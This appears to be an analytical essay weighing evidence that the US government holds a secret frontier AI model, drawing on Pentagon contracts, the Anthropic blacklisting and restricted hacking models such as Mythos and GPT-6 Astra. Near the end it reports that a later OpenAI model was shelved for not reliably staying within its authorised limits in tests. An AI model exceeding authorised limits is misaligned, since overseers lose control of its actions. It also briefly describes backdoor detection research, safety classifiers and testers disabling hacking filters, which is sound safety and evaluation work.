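The public programmes of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, mostly use or study AI models that companies trained. People often suspect the agency of being ahead in AI because it funded the network that grew into the internet. In its AI Cyber Challenge, which finished in August 2025, seven teams built systems that relied on language models from companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to find and repair security holes in software. The systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted.

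IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, has concentrated on what can go wrong with models. Its TrojAI programme looked for ways to detect harmful behaviour that somebody has hidden in a model, and its BENGAL programme studies weaknesses in language models. Both agencies may also have secret programmes. But they work mainly through universities and contractors, so either would need other organisations' chips and engineers to build a frontier model.

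The Air Force Research Laboratory opened a chatbot called NIPRGPT to military staff in June 2024. The laboratory built the service but ran it on publicly available models rather than pre-training a frontier model of its own. GovCIO's *Government Agencies Leverage AI Tools and Large Language Models* reports that Joseph Chapa, an Air Force AI official, gave two reasons why the Air Force was not hosting the big commercial models itself: they were so large that running them in a secure environment was "probably cost prohibitive", and the Air Force had not been given them. His remark is out of date, since company models now run on classified networks. But training a frontier model costs far more than hosting a copy of one, so it is hard to believe that the Air Force could train one while it was struggling to host one, unless Chapa did not know about a secret training programme.

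Some of this work is closed to outsiders. The same laboratory paid more than $100,000 to a generative AI company, and when journalists requested the records of a test, the laboratory released whole pages of redactions (404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages*). We can't tell what the laboratory tested, but the payment was too small to fund a frontier training run, which costs thousands of times as much.

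### Training company models on classified data

A company's model trained on secret data is a more serious candidate for a government lead. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing how to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified material. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises the plan, in which a copy of the model would be trained in a data centre accredited for secret work. The Pentagon would first try the method with unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. It would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see secret material only in rare cases and with a clearance.

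Until then, models on classified networks had used secret documents only through retrieval-augmented generation. When an analyst asks a question, a search program finds relevant files and adds them to the model's input. The model's parameters don't change, so it retains nothing from the files after the session. The search program can also check each user's clearance before fetching a file, a benefit that a supplier describes in The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*.

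Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. The engineers might train the model on thousands or millions of surveillance reports, each paired with the assessment an experienced analyst wrote from it. The model may then recognise code names, follow the agency's formats and notice patterns that no public text describes, without looking anything up.

The tuned model normally has the same design and number of parameters as the original, and most of its general ability comes from the company's pre-training. Tuning adds comparatively little computation. For a given model, training computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so if a company pre-trained on 20 trillion tokens and the Pentagon added 10 billion (both numbers are invented), the Pentagon would use about one two-thousandth as much computation as the company. When the company released a better model, the Pentagon would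 have to repeat the tuning on the new one or fall behind.

This argument is weaker if the Pentagon trains models with reinforcement learning as well as on examples. An agency with many secret problems whose answers it knows could use them to train a model to be much better than the public version at, say, interpreting radar images. But that lead would be in one field, and the agency would still be building on a company's model.

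A model trained on secrets can also repeat them to anyone who asks the right question. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if the whole department used one model, it might reveal information to people who weren't cleared to see it (Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*). The obvious solution is a separate model for each level of secrecy, or even for each programme, but each model would then learn from less data, and somebody would have to maintain them all.

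It is not clear who would hold the weights, the parameter values that make up the trained model. Owning the data doesn't necessarily mean owning a model trained on it. When the Pentagon first signed contracts with four AI companies in 2025, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led its AI centre, wanted to know whether the companies were handing over their weights, according to DefenseScoop. The answer isn't clear from the public contracts. OpenAI has said that its agreement limits its models to the cloud and keeps its own safety systems and security-cleared staff involved, which sounds more like OpenAI running the models itself than handing over the weights.

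Nobody has publicly confirmed that training on classified data has begun. The best evidence that something similar is under way comes from contracts that reporters obtained in a lawsuit. All four companies agreed to terms that cover "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for work such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, as quoted in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). One document also lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as OpenAI models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates".

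It is disputed whether that definition is in the signed contract. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document containing it was the signed contract, then retracted this. OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that the company rejected the wording about refusals (The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026)). But the heading about Mission Models also appears in the February 2026 agreement for classified networks, with all the text under it blacked out. OpenAI therefore seems likely to be adapting models for the Pentagon, but it is unknown whether any of them was trained on secret data.

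US agencies are gaining more places where they could train models. In July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos announced that they would run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside data centres accredited for secret intelligence work, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). An agency could fine-tune a model in such a centre or only run one there, and the two would look much the same from outside.

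### Was the Pentagon "building its own" models?

In the same month as the training plan, several websites reported that the Pentagon was building its own language models. If true, this would be the closest thing to an official admission of a separate government track. The reports all trace back to a Bloomberg interview with Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, given after the department fell out with Anthropic.

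Stanley said, "The Department is actively pursuing multiple LLMs into the appropriate government-owned environments." He added that "engineering work has begun on these LLMs" and that he expected them to be ready for use very soon. Both statements appear in the news site Briefly's summary of the TechCrunch article *The Pentagon is developing alternatives to Anthropic, report says*.

"Government-owned" describes the environments, meaning the computer systems in which the models would run. "Pursuing LLMs into" is clumsy, but "into" only makes sense if the models come from somewhere else. The engineering work is a little more ambiguous. It could in principle mean training a model, but engineers also have to install a company's model on the government's servers, connect it to existing software and get it through security checks before soldiers can use it.

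The meaning shifted as other sites repeated the story. The original article, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), says that the Pentagon was working to "develop alternatives", which is probably the source of the misreading. But it also describes efforts to "install" a different model, which implies that the model already existed. The summary on Briefly then credited the military with developing "independent AI capabilities" so as not to rely on outside vendors. The Mainstream's *Pentagon moves to replace Anthropic AI with new in-house and partner models* (2026) put "in-house" in the headline, although the full quotation directly below doesn't support it. AllMind AI's *The Pentagon is developing alternatives to Anthropic, report says* moved the adjective "government-owned" to the models themselves, saying that the department was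 "building multiple government-owned LLMs".

Other journalists understood Stanley correctly at the time. heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* took him to mean that the Pentagon was integrating other language models, probably including OpenAI's. eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* named OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok as the candidates.

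The Pentagon's actions are better evidence than the grammar. By the start of March it had already begun asking 25 of its "power users" to try possible replacements for Anthropic's models (The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026)). By September the move away from Anthropic was about 90% complete, according to the under secretary in charge of research. He named ChatGPT and Grok as replacements in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Stanley later talked about "getting new models on to GenAI.mil", the Pentagon's internal AI site, as ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports. If he had been announcing a home-made model that would be ready "very soon", some sign of it should have appeared by December.

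Stanley's statement is therefore evidence that the Pentagon uses company models on its own systems. That should slightly lower a reader's confidence that the government has a better model of its own, for the same reason that ordering custom company models does.

### Small models for military work

A state body could still be ahead in one field without a frontier-scale computer, and several firms are pitching roughly that idea to the Pentagon. Smack Technologies raised $32 million in early 2026 for what it calls a "frontier lab for national security". Its co-founder Andrew Markoff, a former Marine special operator, argues in Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* that general models have never learned to plan a large military operation. Such a plan has to match sensors, weapons and escorts to targets, and get them all into place within seconds of each other.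 He says there is no public text to learn this from, so a developer needs people who have done it. At about the same time, the Army announced Project Aria, an effort to develop models and tools for its own operational problems.

Markoff is selling a competing product, and the article includes no test comparing his models with the general ones. Some of the work he describes may also suit conventional planning software, which a general model could learn to operate.

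The case for small models is stronger when the network fails, because the largest models run in data centres, and an enemy can jam the connection or bomb the building. Sherman Williams, who invests in defence start-ups, argues that a model 85% as capable that works on a patchy battlefield network is better than GPT-5 in a data centre that soldiers can't reach. He accepts that no start-up will beat the big companies on tests of reasoning. He says the start-ups aren't trying to "out-train OpenAI" and mostly adapt openly available models for secret use. Many military-specific models therefore start as another developer's general model.

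Two examples from outside the military suggest when a narrow system can outperform the alternatives. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than any other method. DeepMind trained it with computing power equivalent to roughly 100 to 200 graphics chips over a few weeks. The training data included a large collection of measured protein shapes, so DeepMind could check every prediction against a known answer. In 2023 the financial company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter language model trained partly on its own archive of financial documents. Within months, however, other researchers found that GPT-4 did better on several financial tests without such special training.

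A military model that summarises reports or drafts plans is more like BloombergGPT, and the next general model may well overtake it. A system that identifies submarines by sound is more like AlphaFold. Navies have decades of recordings that companies can't access, and they often learn afterwards which vessel made the sound. An agency could plausibly train the best such system in the world on a few hundred chips, at most about a tenth as many as Lux has.

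## What the Pentagon's dependence on commercial models shows

A hidden model should affect how its owner behaves, even if the owner never announces it. If the Pentagon had a general model better than any on the market, it would presumably use that model for its most important work and commercial products for routine tasks. It would have little reason to rush to get each new commercial release, and losing a supplier would be an inconvenience at most. We can compare these predictions with the Pentagon's behaviour because it has bought AI from companies fairly openly since 2024. In 2026 it also removed its main supplier during a war, which is probably the closest outsiders will get to an experiment testing whether it depends on commercial models.

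### Two years of buying

In May 2024 Microsoft switched on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for the US intelligence agencies, on a cloud with no connection to the internet. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports that Microsoft had worked on it for 18 months and that about 10,000 people could in theory use it. The model could read secret files but did not learn from them. Paying subscribers had by then been able to use GPT-4 for nearly 14 months, and the agencies still had to test and accredit the service. A month before the launch, Sheetal Patel, a CIA official, told a conference that there was "a race to get generative AI onto intelligence data" and that she wanted the United States to win it. Her remark suggests that the CIA did not already have something better on its secret networks, though she may not have known if it did.

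Anthropic's Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks in late 2024, through the defence software company Palantir. Until early 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to run there, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. From March 2025 the Pentagon used the government variant, Claude Gov. Judge Rita Lin describes how it differs from the commercial version in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's terms of use allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The commercial version has safeguards that can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity, while Claude Gov only records a risk score, which Anthropic can't see. In 2025 the commercial version refused to answer some questions from researchers at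 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. These differences all concern what the model will do for a user rather than how capable it is.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office described the approach as "commercial-first" and wrote that frontier AI companies "lead development of the most advanced AI models and technologies" (CDAO (2025)).

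GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI site for unclassified work, opened that December with a version of Google's Gemini. Some staff who saw its pop-up advertisement thought their computers had been hacked. By September 2026, the site had 1.7 million users out of a workforce of 3 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum of 9 January 2026, is the clearest statement of what the Pentagon wants from AI companies. Hegseth told the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and to make this a primary criterion for future purchases. He was therefore aiming to be no more than a month behind the public. He would be unlikely to mention a secret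 model in a public memorandum, but if he had one that was better than the public models, he could have left out the deadline, which commits the department to a lot of hurried work to deploy worse ones.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its secret and top-secret networks. It was unclear which of the eight already had permission to operate there, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, welcomed the agreements because they would give military users "the same capabilities civilians have in their everyday lives".

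ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government joined Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August. Officials quoted in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) said ChatGPT Mil would start with chat, files, projects and custom chatbots, with more features to follow. The military edition therefore seems to have started with fewer features than the civilian one.

### The quarrel with Anthropic

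In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing how to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It objected to autonomous warfare partly because it didn't think Claude could do the job reliably. Hegseth's January memorandum then made "any lawful use" compulsory in every AI contract, which left little room for compromise.

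Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin pointed out that the first threat implies Anthropic is a danger to national security, while the second implies it is essential to it.

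Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Claude as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from", according to a sworn account in the court record by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who was there. The government did not dispute her account. Hegseth was trying to convince Anthropic that he could manage without it, so he had good reason to hint at a Pentagon model that could replace Claude, if there was one. He could not have revealed a secret programme to people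 without the right clearance, but he could have used a vaguer word than "vendors".

The Pentagon turned to another commercial supplier after blacklisting Anthropic. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours. The Pentagon was also still discussing a contract with Anthropic. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, emailed the company that "we are very close here" on the wording, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported. Trump had written of Claude, "We don't need it, we don't want it," and expelling its best supplier the day before going to war could suggest that the government had a better model in reserve. But Lin concluded that the officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them, a motive they could have had with or without a better model.

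### Seven months to remove Claude

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth announced a six-month deadline for removing Claude. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of a BBC report, cites several people familiar with the matter who said the Pentagon was still using Claude in late September, for intelligence work and in operations against Iran. They considered it critical for sorting through huge amounts of information. Al Jazeera also reported that US forces had used Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. These details come largely from unnamed people. But the military's use of Claude is not in doubt, because a federal appeals court,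 quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), stated in April that the Pentagon had used it in connection with military operations since 2024.

Estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude depend on what counts as replacing it. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, but that it was slow to rebuild the software that relied on the model, get security approvals and retrain users who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". The insiders who spoke to Axios in March were talking about quality, and thought that ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok could need months to come close to Claude for warfare.

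Removing Claude took a little over seven months. The delay is weak evidence that the Pentagon had no other model, because even with a better secret one, it would have had to disconnect Claude from Maven, the Palantir system in which it organises much of its intelligence, and then connect the replacement. At most, a model already running on secret networks might have passed some of the security reviews beforehand.

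Anthropic could not have switched Claude off either. The California court found it undisputed that the company had no access to its models once the Pentagon had deployed them. The Pentagon depended on Anthropic for the next version and for permission to use the current one as it liked, not for day-to-day operation. If the Pentagon had been training better models itself, it could have kept the old Claude for routine work and ignored the next version.

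### Where the work went

The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from OpenAI and xAI, and that choice is more informative than how long the replacement took. An organisation with its own superior model would probably have moved at least the most sensitive work to it.

On 10 September, when the move was about 90% complete, Michael told reporters it was a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model". According to Vincent, he said American forces would have been worse off if that model had not kept up with the frontier. Michael was talking about planning, and his solution was to have several suppliers because the leading company may change every month. If the Pentagon had had a better model in-house, it would not have needed to worry about which company was leading.

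Michael's phrase "solely reliant" needs some qualification. Staff doing unclassified work already had Gemini, several commands could use a range of models through an Army service called Ask Sage, and the intelligence agencies had Microsoft's isolated GPT-4. He must have meant the Pentagon's own classified networks, where Claude had no publicly known competitor until 2026. But those are also the networks where one would expect to find a secret military model.

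Michael said that soldiers who had tried the newer versions of ChatGPT on Maven liked them "a lot better than Anthropic", and that Grok was much faster than either. He had led the failed negotiations, so he is not a neutral judge. His claim that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" also seems to conflict with the BBC's sources, who said that the forces were still using Claude against Iran in late September. The accounts differ on how far one company's model had replaced another's, but neither mentions a government model.

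On 5 October the Pentagon announced that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". Michael was more guarded on 20 November, when CNBC asked him whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied, "Not for sort of war activities" (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He also ruled out the uses that Anthropic refuses to allow, but he may have been leaving room for others.

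The courts have disagreed about the designation because the Pentagon made it under two different laws. On 27 August Lin ruled that the broader measures were unlawful, partly because they punished Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the narrower designation by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law behind this designation doesn't require a supplier to have hostile intentions, so the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its own systems and contracts. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and in November the government urged it to refuse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the judges to agree to rehear it.

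In the second case, the Pentagon argued that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. That danger would be much smaller if commanders had a better secret model to turn to. The argument doesn't prove that they had no such model, since lawyers choose arguments to win cases, but it fits with everything else the Pentagon did that year.

### Four hours at work, twenty minutes at home

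In September an unnamed US official told Vincent that they paid for Claude privately and could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. This account conflicts with the common assumption that officials have amazing AI at work.

It is also one person's estimate of unspecified work. The official was talking about GenAI.mil, which is for unclassified material, and said little about the quality of the models. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no interface for connecting other software, couldn't work inside the official's email and didn't let users build agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps by itself. The same model can be far more useful in one setting than in another. The Pentagon had also announced in May that GenAI.mil's users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, so either the official lacked a feature that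 others had or the official and the Pentagon meant different things by "agent".

The remark is decent evidence that ordinary staff are worse off than paying customers. It is almost no evidence for or against a hidden programme, because an agency with a secret model would not put it on a website for three million people.

### Could a better model still exist?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who buy or use AI. They might all be excluded from a special access programme, a US classified programme with tighter access and reporting rules than ordinary secret work. In that case, Michael could be sincere but wrong. The Manhattan Project is a precedent, since Truman knew almost nothing about it as vice-president.

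This objection works for most officials but not very well for Hegseth. Truman was outside the chain of command for the bomb, whereas Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, supervised the project and briefed Truman when he became president. Hegseth's position is much more like Stimson's, and his department includes the National Security Agency. It is easier to imagine him not knowing about a programme at the CIA or the Department of Energy.

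Anyone who believes the military has a secret, better model has to give up part of that claim, wherever they think the programme is. If neither the buyers nor the users of military AI know about the model, it isn't doing the work in Iran for which they considered Claude critical. The claim is then only that somebody in the government has better AI, which the military can't use.

A second possibility is that the Pentagon's leaders know about a better model and keep it out of routine use to keep it secret. During the Second World War, Britain could read many German messages but similarly limited how commanders used them, in case Germany noticed and changed its ciphers.

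How well the comparison works depends on what the model is for. An adversary can change a cipher or repair a software flaw, so it makes sense to hold back a system that breaks codes or finds such flaws until it is needed. That reason doesn't apply to a model that summarises reports or plans supplies. Iran could not stop an American model from reading documents faster even if it knew all about the model.

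Holding back a general model is also expensive, because its lead doesn't last. British code-breakers could use a secret method for years. But if a hidden model is six months ahead of commercial ones and its owner waits six months for the right occasion to use it, by then anyone can buy a model just as good. The owner would have to keep paying to train new models to protect an advantage it rarely used.

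The purchases might also be a cover, since a Pentagon that showed no interest in ChatGPT or Claude would look suspicious. The four contracts of 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million, which the department could afford, so cost doesn't rule this out.

But a cover story should avoid attention, and the Pentagon drew a lot of it in 2026. It started a public dispute with its supplier, threatened to use emergency powers and ended up in two federal courts, where it had to submit its records of the decision and the judges published their findings. Nor would a cover story have required the forces to rely on Claude during a real war. The Pentagon could perhaps have run its own model under a company's name, but the company would have had to cooperate, and every user would have seen the secret model's output.

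If we should expect a government to buy company models whether or not it has a secret one, the purchases aren't evidence either way. Someone who explains the purchases as a cover story therefore can't also cite classified contracts or custom versions of Claude as signs of a secret model.

### How much each version of the claim suffers

The likelihood ratios below compare each version with a world in which no hidden model exists. They are judgements, and another reader could reasonably choose different ones.

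| Version of the claim | Likelihood ratio | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US forces already use a secret general model better than any company's | 0.1 | Much weaker |
| The Pentagon's leaders have one but keep it out of routine use | 0.4 | Weaker |
| An agency or a closed programme has one that the buyers don't know about | 0.9 | Hardly changed |
| An agency has a secret system that is ahead in one narrow field | 0.9 to 1 | Hardly changed |

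Suppose a reader starts with a 3% probability that the US government has a hidden general model ahead of every company's, and splits it equally among the first three rows. Accounting for the Pentagon's behaviour lowers the total to about 1.4%. The first version drops from 1% to about 0.1%, while the third, in which the buyers don't know about the hidden model, makes up nearly two-thirds of the new total.

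The 2025 contracts, GenAI.mil, the eight agreements and ChatGPT Mil all follow from one decision to buy AI from companies, so multiplying a separate ratio for each would overstate the evidence. Once we know about that decision, each further purchase adds very little. The break with Anthropic adds more, because the Pentagon had to choose again under pressure and chose other companies.

The fourth row barely changes because the Pentagon could buy ChatGPT for its paperwork and still have the world's best system for identifying submarines by sound. Hacking is a partial exception. Pentagon staff kept using Anthropic's Mythos throughout the dispute, according to the BBC's sources, and in May Michael called the model "a separate national security moment" because of its ability to find security flaws. This makes it somewhat less likely that the Pentagon already had a better general-purpose hacking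 model, though it may still have specialised tools that Mythos can't match.

The Pentagon's purchases are also very weak evidence of whether the government is still training a model of its own. The armed forces would need Claude, ChatGPT or Grok just as much until that model was finished.

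## Government access to models the public cannot use

The Pentagon depends on company models, but officials can sometimes use models that the public can't buy. In April 2026 the NSA was using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to sell to the public because it was so good at hacking. For a while, then, at least part of the government had better AI than the public. How strongly this supports the idea of a separate government track depends on how long the lead lasted and who controlled the model.

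### How the gap arises

A company's own staff are the first to use a new model. The model usually needs several more weeks of work before release, as the America First Policy Institute explains. Engineers train it to refuse harmful requests, improve it on important tasks and build systems that make it cheaper to run. Meanwhile, staff use it for their own programming and research.

Outside testers and a few chosen customers get access next. Some of the testers work for governments, and they may get a version with fewer safeguards than any that will be sold. For example, when Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it switched off the main filters that stop the models from helping hackers.

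A company may also keep selling two versions after release. The public version refuses dangerous requests, while vetted customers with a good reason to make such requests get a more permissive one. In April 2026 OpenAI was offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to federal, state and foreign government offices, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). This part of the gap can last as long as the company thinks the restricted ability is dangerous.

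Money can widen the gap a little. A new model may be too expensive to sell widely at first, but an intelligence agency can afford high prices.

### Claude Mythos from February to June 2026

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos widely on 24 February, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The company had first spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before. Also on 24 February, apparently by coincidence, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the company's engineers were already using a much better model than the version of Claude that the military was about to lose.

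The public learned of Mythos on 26 March because Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them, including a draft announcement in which the company said training was complete. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the company then confirmed the model existed and said a small group of customers was already trying it. Anthropic had used Mythos internally for about a month before the public learned of it.

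On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but restricted it to about 40 partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners, mostly organisations that maintain important software, could use it only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic named 12 of them. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cites two sources who said the NSA was using the model, one of whom said the agency was among the unnamed partners. The NSA's British counterparts also had access, through the AI Security Institute. But some agencies with an obvious need for the model could not use it. At the end of April CISA, which helps to defend civilian government networks, still had no access.

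Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. If a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model by distillation, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed practically as well as Mythos 5.

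An NSA analyst with Mythos 5 therefore didn't have a more intelligent assistant than a member of the public with Fable 5. The two models were about equal at summarising reports or planning supplies. The analyst had an advantage only in subjects where the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from using abilities it had.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the latest pair, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, are also one model. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

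### The test on classified systems

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing on 11 June that Mythos had needed only hours to get into nearly every classified system the government has. He gave the head of the NSA as his source.

An unnamed US official gave a more modest account in Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the model on highly sensitive government systems and that it had found certain weaknesses within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The Economist's defence editor also wrote that an official had told him Warner had misunderstood. By both accounts this was an authorised exercise, in which testers look for weaknesses in their own organisation's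 systems so they can be fixed.

Even the modest version is evidence against a hidden general model that is better at hacking than Mythos. If the NSA already had one, it would probably have run it on its own secret networks first and fixed what it found. But the agency may have kept such a model for attacking foreign networks and never shown it to the people who test American ones, and a new tool can also find flaws that a better one missed. I would put the likelihood ratio at about a half, meaning this evidence is about half as likely if such a model exists as if it doesn't. It overlaps with the Pentagon's eagerness to keep Mythos during its dispute with Anthropic, so it should count for less with a reader who has already allowed for that.

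The NSA was still using Mythos experimentally in August. The New York Times, as summarised in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), reported that the agency was testing the defences of military networks and checking how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, so the public caught up when Fable 5 came out, except on the blocked subjects. The government then had Fable 5 withdrawn for almost three weeks in June, so the end of the gap could also be dated to the model's return.

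| Start | End | Length | Whose lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February: Anthropic's staff begin using Mythos | 9 June: Fable 5 released | 105 days (3.5 months) | The company's, in general ability |
| 7 April: restricted preview announced | 9 June: Fable 5 released | 63 days (2.1 months) | The partners', in general ability |
| 7 April: restricted preview announced | 30 June: government lets Fable 5 return | 84 days (2.8 months) | The partners', not counting Fable 5's first three days on sale |
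| 7 April: restricted preview announced | Still open in December | About 8 months so far | The partners', in hacking |

Some government testers had Mythos before 7 April, when Anthropic published a document that used their results. Their lead in general ability, counting to 9 June, was therefore between two and three and a half months. Computation doubles every four months, so even a lead of three and a half months is less than one doubling. The usual gap is probably shorter, because Mythos was the first model for which Anthropic published a full safety assessment without putting the model on general sale.

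The eight months for hacking are harder to interpret. In June more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many of them said they regularly used other models, including free ones, for the same work. If they are right, the partners' real lead was shorter than the table shows. But they were asking the government to lift its restrictions on Mythos, so they had a reason to play down its abilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute tested Mythos and judged it substantially better at attacking computer systems than any earlier model. Mythos may have been far ahead in April, and other companies may have partly caught up by summer. In August Defense One described a growing family of models with similar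 abilities.

Most officials did not get models before the public did. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went on public sale in July, but federal customers could not get them through the company's government-approved service until August, about a month later. While ordinary civil servants waited for GPT-5.6, some NSA analysts had Mythos.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a shorter gap in general ability. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported OpenAI's warning that the unreleased model might have reached "critical", the highest level of hacking ability on the company's risk scale. OpenAI confirmed that it had in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. Two days later, the company began giving selected organisations access and planned to include paying ChatGPT subscribers within days.

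The public therefore knew about Astra for 27 days before OpenAI began releasing it. OpenAI's own lead must have been longer, since it had to train and test the model before it could issue a warning. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI researchers saying that an unreleased model was already being tested in early May. If that was an early Astra, the company was about four months ahead of the public, but it could equally have been GPT-5.6.

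Like Fable 5, the public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's full abilities to a small group of testers, and the company planned to relax the safeguards gradually for customers in Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Again, the versions share one underlying model but have different safeguards. The AI Security Institute had tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, according to a September report in The Next Web, so at least one government body had used a version that the public still can't.

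By December, the restricted users' lead in hacking had reached about three months, counting from the start of September. These users include non-Americans and people who are not officials. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the European Union's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access to its cyber models. OpenAI advertises this advantage and shares it with many organisations, so it is hardly the secret lead that believers in a separate track have in mind.

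In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's lead over the public with that model has no end date. The report gives no sign that a government agency has the model, and the reported fault would make it risky for a government too.

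### The June executive order

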